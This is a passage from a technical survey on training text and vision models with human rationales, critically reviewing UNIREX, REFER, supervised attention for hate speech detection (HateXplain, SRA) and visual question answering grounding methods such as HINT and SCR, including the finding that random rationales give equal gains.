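Integrated gradients did better than the human highlights on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Chan and colleagues note that it is computed from the predictor itself, while the highlights contain no information about the predictor. The difference in sufficiency is more certain than the difference in comprehensiveness, because comprehensiveness for the highlights had a standard deviation of 0.088. The test also puts human highlights at a disadvantage. Every word is either marked or not, so picking the top 1% or 5% of a sentence means choosing arbitrarily among the marked words, whereas integrated gradients can rank the most influential word first.

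The unmarked words, a useful control, had slightly higher comprehensiveness than the human highlights, so by that score alone they are as good an explanation. Sufficiency distinguishes the two, presumably because few of the unmarked words express a sentiment. Faithfulness training can evidently raise comprehensiveness for some very poor explanations, but it can't make every explanation score equally well.

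### Guessing the prediction from the highlights

Chan and colleagues also checked plausibility directly with a user study. They showed five annotators highlights from several systems on 50 test sentences from SST. Each system highlighted as many tokens as the human rationale did. The annotators first guessed which label the model had predicted. In a second task, they saw the prediction and rated how well the highlights fitted it, from 1 to 5.

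| Highlights | Correct guesses (%) | Fit with prediction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | – |
| Human | 81.2 | 4.00 |
| UNIREX, separate extractor, both goals | 83.6 | 3.96 |
| UNIREX, integrated gradients, both goals | 72.0 | 3.26 |
| A2R+P | 41.2 | 2.97 |

A2R is a select-then-predict model from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021). Its extractor computes attention weights and uses them to select words. One predictor receives only the selected words, while another receives the whole text weighted by attention and helps train the first. Chan and colleagues added a rationale loss and called the result A2R+P. On SST, A2R+P had an AUPRC of 85.6, about the same as the best UNIREX system, but people who saw its highlights guessed its predictions correctly less often than chance.

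The highlights fitted the correct label, but the model had often predicted the other one. For "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", A2R+P predicted a positive review. Its highlights, like the human ones, pointed to a negative review, and all five annotators gave them the lowest rating for fit with the prediction. The extractor had learned to highlight words that support the correct label, as in the earlier example of the "boring" Spielberg film, and an overlap score can't reveal the mismatch.

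This doesn't fully account for the 41.2%. A2R+P had a test accuracy of 81.3%, so someone who always guessed the correct label should have matched its predictions on about four sentences in five. A2R+P predicted "positive" for all six examples the paper prints, three of which are clearly negative. Perhaps the study used a training run that predicted "positive" for nearly everything. The mismatch between highlights and predictions is real, but 41.2% probably exaggerates how common it was for A2R+P in general.

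The other results are weak evidence of how well highlights explain a model. Annotators agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' κ (like Cohen's κ, but for more than two people) of 0.25 for the guesses and 0.16 for the ratings. In the rows with no highlights and with human highlights, there was no model prediction to guess, so Chan and colleagues counted the correct label as the right answer. People chose it less often with human highlights (81.2%) than with none (92.0%), which is hard to explain if the highlights were helping. When a classifier is right about 94% of the time, people can usually guess its prediction from the sentence alone.

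### What the composite score hides

Chan and colleagues rank systems with a composite called normalized relative gain. For each measure, they rescale a system's result by the best and worst results in the comparison:

scaled score = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

The UNIREX paper then averages the scaled scores within each of three groups (faithfulness, plausibility and task performance) and averages the three results. By this measure, its best configuration beat the strongest baselines by 32.9% on average over the five datasets.

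A system can score well on the composite while failing at one of the three goals. On Movie Reviews, the separate extractor trained for agreement alone scored 1.000 for plausibility, 0.978 for task performance and 0.024 for faithfulness. The predictor hardly used the extractor's highlights, yet the extractor's composite of 0.667 is higher than the 0.601 for integrated gradients with faithfulness training, which scored 0.744 for faithfulness.

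Averaging comprehensiveness with sufficiency can also hide a poor result on one of them. A select-then-predict model has a sufficiency of zero by construction, which usually gives it the maximum on half of the faithfulness score. L2E, a baseline that trains an extractor to imitate integrated gradients, had a comprehensiveness of only 0.012 on SST, so deleting its chosen words made almost no difference to the model's output. Its sufficiency was also close to zero, at 0.009, which was enough to give it a higher faithfulness score than integrated gradients itself (0.487 to 0.297).

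### The contrary result from REFER

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, reported that training for agreement alone left faithfulness high. On e-SNLI, their system scored 0.72 for faithfulness on the composite's scale when they trained it this way, against 0.48 for UNIREX's separate extractor. They copied the UNIREX results from the earlier paper. Because the scale depends on which systems are in the comparison, the composite for UNIREX's separate extractor with both goals fell from 0.857 to 0.830 on identical raw scores. The raw scores are therefore a better basis for comparison:

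| System on e-SNLI | Explanation losses | AUPRC | Compr. | Suff. | Task F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIREX, separate extractor | Agreement | 87.9 | 0.311 | 0.371 | 90.8 |
| REFER | None | 21.1 | 0.243 | 0.205 | 90.5 |
| REFER | Agreement | 84.1 | 0.313 | 0.177 | 87.8 |
| REFER | Faithfulness | 59.6 | 0.305 | 0.000 | 90.7 |
| REFER | Agreement and faithfulness | 87.1 | 0.309 | 0.040 | 91.1 |

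With the agreement loss alone, REFER and UNIREX have the same comprehensiveness, and REFER does better only on sufficiency. The results on CoS-E are similar: comprehensiveness was 0.183 for REFER and 0.180 for UNIREX, but REFER had the better sufficiency, at 0.210 compared with 0.390.

REFER's design probably explains most of this. Like UNIREX's separate version, it has two language models, but it lets losses pass back from the predictor to the extractor. It adds noise to the extractor's scores and selects the top words, then repeats the selection after shifting the scores in the direction that should reduce the loss. The difference between the two selections estimates the gradient. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also describe the predictor as working from the selected words. If so, it was trained on fragments and should lose less confidence than an ordinary classifier when the rest of the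 text is deleted. However, their equations compute the task loss on the complete text, which makes this less certain.

The version without explanation losses supports this account. Its selections had little in common with the annotators' highlights, yet its sufficiency was already 0.205. So 0.166 of the 0.194 difference between the two systems was present before REFER learned anything from human highlights. The agreement loss raised REFER's comprehensiveness from 0.243 to 0.313. But UNIREX reached 0.311 with a predictor that the highlights could not have affected, so REFER may have started to select words that a classifier for this task uses anyway. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also did not test REFER on Movie Reviews or MultiRC, where UNIREX's highlights had fitted the predictor worst. Their result shows that a suitable design can achieve both agreement and good sufficiency, but it is not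 evidence that learning from human highlights produces faithfulness.

On e-SNLI, token F1 was 0.80 for correct predictions and 0.70 for wrong ones, so the highlights still matched the human ones fairly well when the model was wrong. Sufficiency was three times worse for wrong predictions (0.157 against 0.049), and comprehensiveness was slightly lower.

### Training on the scores that measure success

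UNIREX and REFER both train on losses closely related to the scores they report. This is legitimate if the training makes a predictor rely on the highlighted words in complete texts. But the predictor could also learn a special response to texts with words missing, like the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues deliberately built. The margin in L_comp may encourage this response. A two-class predictor with no evidence should give each label a probability of 0.5, which makes the difference in L_comp about −0.67. If the margin is larger than that, the predictor can lower its loss further by giving the wrong label a higher probability when the rationale is removed.

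One of UNIREX's own experiments gives some reason for concern. With the shared encoder on SST, Chan and colleagues trained for agreement plus either faithfulness loss, or both:

| Faithfulness loss | Compr. | Suff. |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness only | 0.350 | 0.310 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.166 | 0.152 |
| Both | 0.302 | 0.113 |

Training on comprehensiveness alone gave the best comprehensiveness, but sufficiency was worse (0.310) than for the separate extractor with no faithfulness training (0.255). Chan and colleagues conclude that the two losses complement each other. They may be right, but if the comprehensiveness loss had simply made the predictor rely more on the highlighted words, those words should also have supported the prediction better on their own. In the toy predictor, moving weight onto "great" improves both scores.

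UNIREX presents a transfer experiment as evidence that the gains are general. The experiment scores models trained on SST on other datasets without further training. The separate extractor with both goals beat three-step integrated gradients on comprehensiveness by 0.20 on SST and by 0.16 to 0.20 on Yelp and Amazon reviews. On hate speech, offensive language and irony, the advantage shrank to between 0.02 and 0.04. The advantage in sufficiency shrank much less. A predictor that had adapted to short fragments would show this pattern too, so the experiment can't show which kind of change took place.

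Ghasemi Madani and Minervini ran a more informative test, using complete texts from HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that judge whether one sentence follows from another by looking for shared words. Such a model would wrongly conclude from "The judges admired the doctors" that the doctors admired the judges. When REFER was trained on e-SNLI with the explanation losses, its sufficiency on HANS improved from 0.305 to 0.071 and its comprehensiveness from 0.272 to 0.320, but its accuracy went from 67.1% to 66.1%. The model's explanations scored much better, but it was no better at avoiding the shortcut. Human highlights may have been poorly suited to correcting this fault, since marking "judges", "admired" and "doctors" in both sentences would not indicate that their order matters.

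## Hate speech classifiers whose attention is trained on annotators' highlights

Moderators who review posts that a classifier has flagged as hateful may want to know which words led to the decision. Attention weights can offer an answer with little extra computation, since the classifier already produces them, and several research groups have trained them to match the words that annotators highlighted. Unlike UNIREX's separate extractor, attention is part of how the classifier makes its prediction. But earlier layers mix information between words, so the classifier may still rely on the same words as before, even after its attention is trained.

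### HateXplain and its target for attention

Most of this work uses the dataset from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), which was built from 20,148 Twitter and Gab posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority label was used. The researchers set aside the 919 posts that received three different labels. If the majority label was hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words that could justify it, though they had not always chosen that label themselves. On average, they highlighted about 5.5 of a post's 23 tokens.

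Suppose three annotators highlight the invented post "Send those vermin back home". The first marks "vermin", the second "those vermin" and the third "send those vermin". The share of annotators who marked each word, r̄, is then 1/3, 2/3, 1, 0 and 0. Attention weights add up to 1, so Mathew and colleagues convert the shares into a target that does too:

t_i = exp(r̄_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(r̄_j / τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply the target favours the marked words. At τ = 1, "vermin" gets a weight of only 0.34 and each unmarked word gets 0.12. At τ = 0.2, they get 0.81 and 0.005. For normal posts, which have no highlights, every word gets the same weight. If a_i is the model's attention to word i, the full loss is

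L = L_task − λ · Σ_i t_i log a_i

In BERT, the loss applies to the last layer's attention from a special token at the start of the text. That token's final representation determines the label. Mathew and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.001 to 100 and got the best classification with 100.

This target reveals part of the label. To match it, attention must be even on normal posts and concentrated on the others, so the network has to distinguish the two. The attention loss is therefore partly a second classification loss, and it could improve accuracy even if the label layer makes no more use of the highlighted words.

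The table shows each score without supervised attention, then with it. The recurrent network is an older design that reads the post word by word in both directions.

| Score | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 (classification) | 0.614 → 0.629 | 0.674 → 0.687 |
| Attention: token F1 | 0.369 → 0.506 | 0.497 → 0.411 |
| Attention: AUPRC | 0.643 → 0.841 | 0.778 → 0.626 |
| Attention: comprehensiveness | 0.278 → 0.281 | 0.447 → 0.424 |
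| Attention: sufficiency | 0.001 → 0.039 | 0.057 → 0.160 |
| LIME: AUPRC | 0.650 → 0.685 | 0.747 → 0.722 |
| LIME: comprehensiveness | 0.308 → 0.343 | 0.436 → 0.500 |
| LIME: sufficiency | −0.075 → −0.075 | 0.008 → 0.004 |
| Bias: within a community | 0.653 → 0.691 | 0.762 → 0.807 |
| Bias: harmless mentions | 0.662 → 0.636 | 0.709 → 0.745 |
| Bias: toxic mentions | 0.668 → 0.674 | 0.757 → 0.763 |

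In the recurrent network, training attention on the annotators' highlights made it agree with them much more, but comprehensiveness hardly changed and sufficiency got worse. In BERT, agreement fell even though the loss was designed to raise it. The reason is unclear, but Mathew and colleagues tuned the number of supervised attention heads (parallel sets of attention weights), so unsupervised heads may have contributed to the agreement score.

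LIME's scores are a better guide than attention to whether the classifier itself changed, because the loss did not train them. Their agreement with the annotators' highlights changed much less than attention's did. In the recurrent network, LIME's AUPRC rose by 0.035, compared with 0.198 for attention, and in BERT it fell by 0.025. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* reports a similar pattern in its film review experiment.

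The three bias scores measure how well a classifier separates toxic posts (hateful or offensive) from normal ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The first uses only posts that mention a given community. The second compares normal posts that mention it with toxic posts that don't, and the third compares toxic posts that mention it with normal posts that don't. Each score is averaged over ten communities, with extra weight on the worst results. Five of the six scores improved. These improvements are the paper's best evidence that supervision changed the classifiers, because the scores come from predictions on complete posts, but they don't show that the classifiers now rely on the highlighted words.

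### Supervising one attention head out of 144

A more recent system gets much higher agreement from BERT. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, introduced Supervised Rational Attention (SRA). BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and SRA supervises a single head in the ninth layer. Its loss is

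L = L_task + α · (1/n) · Σ_i (a_i − r_i)²

where n is the number of tokens and r_i is 1 if at least half of the annotators marked word i. The second term applies only to hateful and offensive posts. It is smallest when the marked words share all of the attention equally.

The researchers trained SRA on HateXplain and on HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments, and averaged the main results over five random seeds. On HateXplain, SRA's macro F1 was 0.682. Their claim of "2.4× better explainability" compares SRA's IOU F1 of 0.539 with the 0.222 of Mathew and colleagues' supervised recurrent network. Compared with the attention of the unsupervised BERT in the table above, SRA had a higher token F1 (0.651 versus 0.497) but a slightly lower AUPRC (0.753 versus 0.778).

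The faithfulness scores did not improve consistently. Compared with the same BERT, sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.447 to 0.417. Even this comparison is loose, because Eilertsen and colleagues took the BERT scores from the earlier paper and give no faithfulness scores for their own classifier without supervision. On the Portuguese comments, SRA had a higher token F1 than LIME on an ordinary classifier (0.745 versus 0.670) but much lower comprehensiveness (0.454 versus 0.909). SRA's precision was much higher than LIME's and its recall about the same, so it highlighted fewer words, which may explain part of the gap in comprehensiveness.

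The most informative result is a series of HateXplain classifiers that differ in the weight α:

| α | Token F1 | Macro F1 | Bias: within a community |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.122 | 0.671 | 0.717 |
| 0.05 | 0.540 | 0.670 | 0.714 |
| 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.669 | 0.713 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.712 |
| 100 | 0.678 | 0.694 | 0.716 |

The supervised head went from almost no agreement with annotators to strong agreement, while classification performance and bias hardly changed. Eilertsen and colleagues see this stability as an advantage, since the explanations improve without making classification or bias worse. We would also expect it if one head had learned to mark the annotators' words and the rest of the network worked as before. The other 143 heads can still use anything in the post. The choice of head also made little difference, with token F1 between 0.648 and 0.657 across the 12 heads in that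 layer, so apparently any head can learn the task. The classifier may already have relied on the highlighted words, in which case the new highlights would be accurate, but the training would not have caused the reliance.

SRA scored lower than Mathew and colleagues' supervised BERT within communities (0.714 against 0.807) and higher on toxic mentions (0.835 against 0.763). Eilertsen and colleagues attribute this pattern to rationale supervision. But in the sweep, their classifier without that supervision (α = 0) already scored 0.717 and 0.817, so most of both differences must come from something else in the setup.

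In one example from Eilertsen and colleagues, a post uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way. SRA correctly labels the post normal, but the supervised head puts 99% of its attention on the slur. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that this attention may help the model recognise friendly use. But the loss trained the head only on toxic posts, where annotators usually mark slurs, so the head may just have learned to find slurs. The highlight could mislead a moderator, because a slur is typically a reason to label a post toxic.

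*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) extends the method to another kind of highlight by training attention on words that experts linked to moral categories such as harm, fairness and loyalty.

### When the annotators disagree

All of these losses need a single target per post, but people highlight different words. Mathew and colleagues found an average overlap (IOU) of 0.54 between two annotators, compared with 0.36 between random highlights. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of only 0.35 on what appears to be the same data. Annotators also disagree about labels. In one of the paper's examples, two annotators chose "hateful", while the third chose "offensive" and marked several words that the others had left out. Combining their highlights into one target mixes reasons for two different labels.

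The way researchers combine annotators' highlights determines what the attention learns. In "Send those vermin back home", one of three annotators highlighted "send", two highlighted "those" and all three highlighted "vermin". A majority vote keeps "those" and "vermin", so SRA's loss trains the model to put half of its attention on each. The union of all highlights also includes "send", so the target becomes a third on each word. Only a graded target preserves the differences in how many annotators chose each word. With the annotators' shares rescaled to add up to 1, it puts 0.17 on "send", 0.33 on "those" and 0.50 on "vermin".

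Muscato and colleagues retrained SRA with several such targets. The graded versions also learn from the mix of labels the annotators gave instead of the majority label.

| Target | Token F1 | AUPRC | Compr. | Suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English (HateXplain)** | | | | |
| Majority | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| Union | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.428 | −0.031 |
| Random | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.380 | −0.010 |
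| Graded, cross-entropy | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.332 | 0.012 |
| Graded, KL divergence | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.406 | −0.033 |
| **Portuguese (HateBRXplain)** | | | | |
| Majority | 0.745 | 0.831 | 0.454 | −0.036 |
| Union | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.259 | 0.080 |
| Random | 0.535 | 0.694 | 0.268 | 0.073 |
| Graded, cross-entropy | 0.322 | 0.663 | 0.142 | 0.289 |
| Graded, KL divergence | 0.655 | 0.814 | 0.388 | 0.040 |

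On the English posts, the graded target with KL divergence gave the best agreement and sufficiency, though the majority and union targets had slightly higher comprehensiveness. On the Portuguese comments, the majority target was best on all four scores. Macro F1 varied by no more than 0.023 in either language. Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets generally help, which fits the English results better than the Portuguese ones.

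The target probably doesn't explain all of these differences. Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ only by a term that the model can't affect, so with the same rescaled target they should train the attention in the same way, apart from a constant factor. Yet token F1 was 0.474 with one and 0.681 with the other. The Portuguese comments had two annotators, so a word marked by either one meets SRA's threshold of half. Under that rule the majority and union targets would be identical, but their token F1 scores are 0.745 and 0.556. The majority rows repeat the explanation scores from the SRA paper, which averaged five runs, while the new rows come from a single random seed. Scaling, implementation or chance could therefore have affected the scores as much as the target did.

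The random target is also puzzling, because a model trained on words drawn at random from the whole post could hardly reach a token F1 of 0.635 against human highlights. Perhaps the random words were drawn only from those that somebody had highlighted, or perhaps the score was computed against the random target itself.

In these results, plausibility and faithfulness seem to rise together. Across the five versions of SRA, the correlation between token F1 and comprehensiveness is 0.81 in English and 0.98 in Portuguese. This is the strongest evidence here that matching human highlights makes attention more faithful, but there is a simpler explanation. Any competent hate speech classifier probably relies on insults to some extent, so an attention head that finds them will score better on both measures than one that misses them, even if all five classifiers rely on the same words.

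The relationship also disappears when Muscato and colleagues calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency by weakening each word in proportion to its attention instead of deleting it. Over nine or ten systems per language, the correlation between AUPRC and this version of comprehensiveness was −0.28 in English and −0.12 in Portuguese. With so few systems, a correlation would have to reach roughly 0.63 to be significant, so neither result rules out a relationship in either direction.

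Disagreement affects the test labels too. SRA misclassified 597 of 1,922 test posts, and two researchers who reviewed these errors judged that 335 had questionable labels. Without those posts, macro F1 rose from 0.682 to 0.796. But the researchers reviewed only misclassified posts, so removing any of them was bound to raise the score.

### The debate over attention as explanation

A 2019 dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions is directly relevant to trained attention. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared unsupervised attention weights in recurrent networks with input gradients and with the effect of deleting one word at a time. On IMDb film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network that encoded each word separately, which suggests that mixing information between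 words lowers the correlation.

They also replaced the attention weights of trained networks. For many texts, they found very different weights that changed the output by less than 0.01. In one negative review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the prediction unchanged. Someone who saw only the second set of weights would explain the decision differently.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had trained a network to produce those replacement weights, whereas the original weights came from a component trained with the rest of the network. They added that an explanation can be valid even if others exist. To test whether attention mattered at all, they trained networks with attention fixed to be equal for every word. On news articles, F1 only fell from 0.964 to 0.960, so the network hardly needed attention and attention therefore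 explained little. On hospital records of patients who might have diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the attention weights from the recurrent network to guide a simple model that reads each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this model's F1 was 0.753, compared with 0.404 when every word had equal weight. The learned weights had clearly captured something about which words were informative. However, training can also shift attention away from the words a model uses while its predictions stay nearly the same. They conclude that whether attention is explanation depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations.

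*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful scores for input words would choose attention over attribution methods designed to produce them. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) said the debate was unlikely to end soon.

Jain and Wallace mention tying attention to human rationales as a promising direction, but such training removes one of the better reasons for trusting attention. In ordinary training, a network learns to attend to a word mainly when doing so helps the prediction. With a rationale loss, it also learns to attend to words because annotators marked them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's second test would not distinguish these two causes, since the words people highlight are informative whether or not the original network used them.

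### Evidence that the classifier itself changed

A more convincing demonstration would use an explanation that the loss did not train. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) show why in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, where they applied a rationale loss to attention, integrated gradients, LIME or gradients multiplied by the input. On HateXplain, the top words by attention best matched annotators' highlights (a token F1 of 0.58, against 0.39 for integrated gradients), but deleting the top words by integrated gradients lowered the classifier's confidence more (0.72 to 0.64). They conclude that the training improved both plausibility and faithfulness, but they give no explanation scores for the classifier without a rationale loss, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

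In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) gave RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, an extra layer that predicts the annotators' highlights. They then estimated each word's influence on the classifier with integrated gradients and with SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. Agreement with annotators rose on both methods, though neither was used in training, which suggests that the classifier learned to use the highlighted words more. But their full system also has a loss that discourages the encoder from representing which community a post targets, so its advantage over ordinary RoBERTa may not come from the highlights alone.

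A more direct check for SRA is to fix the supervised head's attention to be equal for every word and count how many predictions change. If few do, the classifier doesn't need that head's pattern of attention, though it may still use the same words through other heads. Replacing words in complete posts could show whether it does. For example, changing "vermin" to "visitors" in "Send those vermin back home" should lower the classifier's confidence that the post is hateful, and should lower it more after supervision than before. Kamp and colleagues' mixed results for supervised attention suggest that the answer may depend on the model and the task.

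A classifier that really relies on the highlighted words may still not do what moderators want. Annotators often highlight the name of the targeted group along with the insult, so a classifier that learns to rely on both could become more likely to flag harmless posts that mention the group. In Mathew and colleagues' recurrent network, the score for harmless mentions fell from 0.662 to 0.636 after supervision, the only one of the six bias scores to get worse.

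## Visual question answering models trained to look where people look

A rationale loss can make a model more accurate even if the rationales are wrong. The clearest evidence comes from visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture, such as "What color are the bananas?" Several groups trained such models to depend on the parts of the picture that people consider relevant. Accuracy rose on a test designed to catch models that ignore the picture, and the researchers took this as a sign of better reasoning. Then another group repeated the training with deliberately irrelevant rationales, and accuracy rose by the same amount.

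### Questions that give away their answers

The wording of a question often predicts its answer. Wu and Mooney (2019) note in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* that about 40% of questions beginning with "what sport" have the answer "tennis". A model can learn to answer "tennis" whatever the picture shows, and this will raise its score on an ordinary test with the same answer frequencies.

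Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged an existing dataset to remove this reward. They grouped questions by their opening words and answer, so "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" fall into one group if both answers are "white". They then put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The resulting dataset is called VQA-CP, short for visual question answering under changing priors. In its first version, the most frequent answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

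Every model tested did much worse on the new split. In the second version, accuracy for a model that received only the question fell from 43.0% to 16.0%, and the winner of a 2016 competition fell from 59.7% to 36.3%. But as a side effect of the design, a model can also improve its score just by giving the usual training answers to a question opening less often, because those answers are wrong in the test.

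### HINT and SCR

Most of the experiments use a model called UpDn. An object detector finds regions in the picture, usually 36, and describes each as a list of numbers. UpDn gives each region an attention weight that depends on the question, then combines the weighted average of the lists with the question to score the possible answers.

HINT, which Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Taking a HINT*, trains UpDn on a dataset called VQA-HAT. Its annotators saw a blurred picture and sharpened the regions they needed to answer a question. The resulting maps cover about 6% of the questions. HINT turns each map into a score for every detected object:

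s = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

E_in is the average value of the map inside the object's box, and E_out is the average outside it. The model's own importance score for object r is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score o with respect to the object's features P:

α_r = Σ_i ∂o/∂P_i^r

The two kinds of score have different scales, so HINT compares only their order. Its loss adds up the gaps between all pairs of objects that the model ranks in the opposite order from people:

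L = Σ_misranked pairs |α_r' − α_r| + λ · L_task

Suppose people's scores for a picture of green bananas are 0.8 for the bananas, 0.5 for the fruit stand and 0.2 for a sign. The model's importance scores for "green" are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. It wrongly ranks the stand above the bananas by 0.3 and the sign above the bananas by 0.1, so the ranking loss is 0.4. Training can lower this loss by raising the bananas' score or by shrinking all the scores. If all three shrink to a tenth of their size, the loss falls to 0.04 but the order is still wrong.

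On VQA-CP, HINT raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same ranking loss to attention weights instead of gradients left accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that gradients describe the model better than attention does, because later layers can ignore the picture even when the attention is right. When they masked objects one at a time, the effects had a rank correlation of 0.48 with gradients and 0.10 with attention. Later evidence is mixed. Ying and colleagues tested UpDn models also trained on partly masked pictures and found that attention did better than simple gradients on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

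Selvaraju and colleagues also asked 42 crowd workers which of two image captioning models seemed more reasonable, judging by maps of which parts of the image mattered for a given word. The workers preferred the HINT-trained model in 49.9% of responses and the original in 33.1%. They concluded that HINT makes models more trustworthy. However, both maps were for a word from the correct caption, whether or not the model would have chosen it, so the workers could judge how plausible the maps looked but could not check them against the model's behaviour. Caption quality hardly changed, with a standard score rising from 0.90 to 0.92 on one version of the data and falling from 1.06 to 1.04 on another.

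Wu and Mooney's system, SCR (self-critical reasoning), adds a penalty for wrong answers. In their example, the model says that a man is eating a hot dog, a common answer in training, although he is eating a banana. Its sensitivity to the banana is high for "banana", as it should be, but also for "hot dog". SCR measures the sensitivity S(a, v) of answer a to object v by summing gradients, as HINT does, but uses the answer's probability. It then applies two losses:

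L_infl = min_{i∈I} Σ_{j∉I} max(S(a*, v_j) − S(a*, v_i), 0)

L_crit = Σ_{a∈B} w(a) · (S(a, v*) − S(a*, v*))

Here a* is the correct answer and I is a set of objects taken from the human rationale. The first loss is zero when at least one object in I matters at least as much as every object outside it, so SCR does not need a full ranking. The object in I that comes closest to meeting this condition is v*. B is a set of up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one, and the second loss makes them less sensitive to v*. The weight w(a) is small when a is a near-synonym of the correct answer, as "cattle" is of "cow".

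With the VQA-HAT maps, SCR reached 49.2% on VQA-CP, compared with 39.7% for UpDn alone. It reached 49.5% when Wu and Mooney used written explanations instead, extracting the nouns and matching them to detected objects. A version without human rationales, which took the nouns from the question and its answer, reached 48.5%, although the objects it picked included only a little over half of those in the human sets. This was an early sign that the human rationales might not be responsible for most of the gain.

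### Training on irrelevant and random rationales

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this directly. They trained HINT and SCR on human rationales, then on three replacements. The first replaced each human score s with 1 − s, so that the least relevant objects counted as the most important. The second gave every object a random score and kept it throughout training. The third drew new random scores on every pass through the data, so the model could not learn to depend on the same wrong objects. Each result is an average over five runs.

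| Rationales used in training | HINT: training set | HINT: test | SCR: training set | SCR: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

Statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy between any two versions of HINT, or any two of SCR, trained on different rationales. Every version differed clearly from UpDn. The HINT models trained on human and on replacement rationales were right or wrong together on 90% to 92% of test questions. Those trained on different replacements agreed slightly more often, on 94% to 97%. The human rationales may therefore have changed some answers, but about as often for the worse as for the better.

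Random rationales are a useful control for any system with a rationale loss. The usual baseline, a model trained without that loss, lacks both the information in the rationales and the extra training pressure. A model trained on random rationales lacks only the information. The earlier HINT and SCR papers compared their models mainly with the usual baseline, so their results could not separate the effect of the information from that of the pressure.

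### The regularization account

Shrestha and colleagues propose that the losses act as regularization, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They suggest that HINT and SCR disturb the model enough to weaken its tendency to give answers that were common in training. The table is consistent with this explanation, as accuracy on the training set fell by 8 to 14 percentage points in every version.

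To test the idea further, they dropped rationales altogether and trained UpDn with

L = BCE(p, correct answers) + λ · BCE(p, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the loss UpDn normally uses for its answer scores p. The second term pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, including the correct one. It contains no information about the picture, yet test accuracy reached 48.9% when the penalty applied to a fixed 1% of training questions and 48.2% when it applied to all of them.

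Nearly all of HINT's improvement came from yes/no questions. With human rationales, accuracy on them rose from 41.1% to 65.2%, while accuracy on questions outside the yes/no and number categories went from 47.2% to 47.5%. "No" is the more common answer in the training set and "yes" in the test set, so a weaker preference for "no" raises test accuracy.

Test accuracy can rise even if the model uses the picture no better than before. Suppose the wording of a question contributes 1.4 to the log-odds of "no", which alone would give "no" a probability of 0.80, and something in the picture contributes 1.0 towards "yes". The total favours "no" by 0.4, so the model answers "no". If training halves the contribution of the wording to 0.7, the total favours "yes" by 0.3, and the answer changes. Accuracy then rises on the test set, where "yes" is usually correct, and falls on the training set, where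 "no" is usually correct. The picture's contribution has not changed, and it may come from an object that has nothing to do with the question.

The account describes the effect convincingly but only partly explains the mechanism. If an answer is correct for a share q of similar questions, the loss with the extra penalty is smallest when the model gives that answer a score of p = q/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, this halves every score but keeps the answers in the same order, so a model that fully minimized this loss on all questions would answer as before. The gain must therefore depend on the path of training. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained model with a low learning rate and reported its accuracy after eight passes through the data.

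The equal averages also hide a difference between question types in SCR, which is a good reason to report the types separately. On questions outside the yes/no and number categories, SCR scored 48.0% with human rationales and 45.1% with fixed random ones. On yes/no questions, it scored 70.3% with human rationales and 74.7% with random ones. Human rationales may have helped with questions that depend more on the picture, while random ones may have done more to weaken the preference for "no".

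Training on human rationales did change the models' explanations. The rank correlation between HINT's importance scores and the human ones was 0.10, compared with 0.01 for UpDn, about 0.05 after training on random scores and slightly below zero after training on irrelevant ones. Shrestha and colleagues also counted a correct answer as improperly grounded if the object it was most sensitive to was not among the three most relevant according to people. HINT trained on human rationales had the lowest rate of improper grounding of any version, at 70.2%, while the rate for SCR was 80.2%. Choosing at random from the 36 objects would fail about 92% of the time, so HINT had learned something about where people look, but this didn't make it more accurate than HINT trained on random scores.

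### VisFIS and its four added losses

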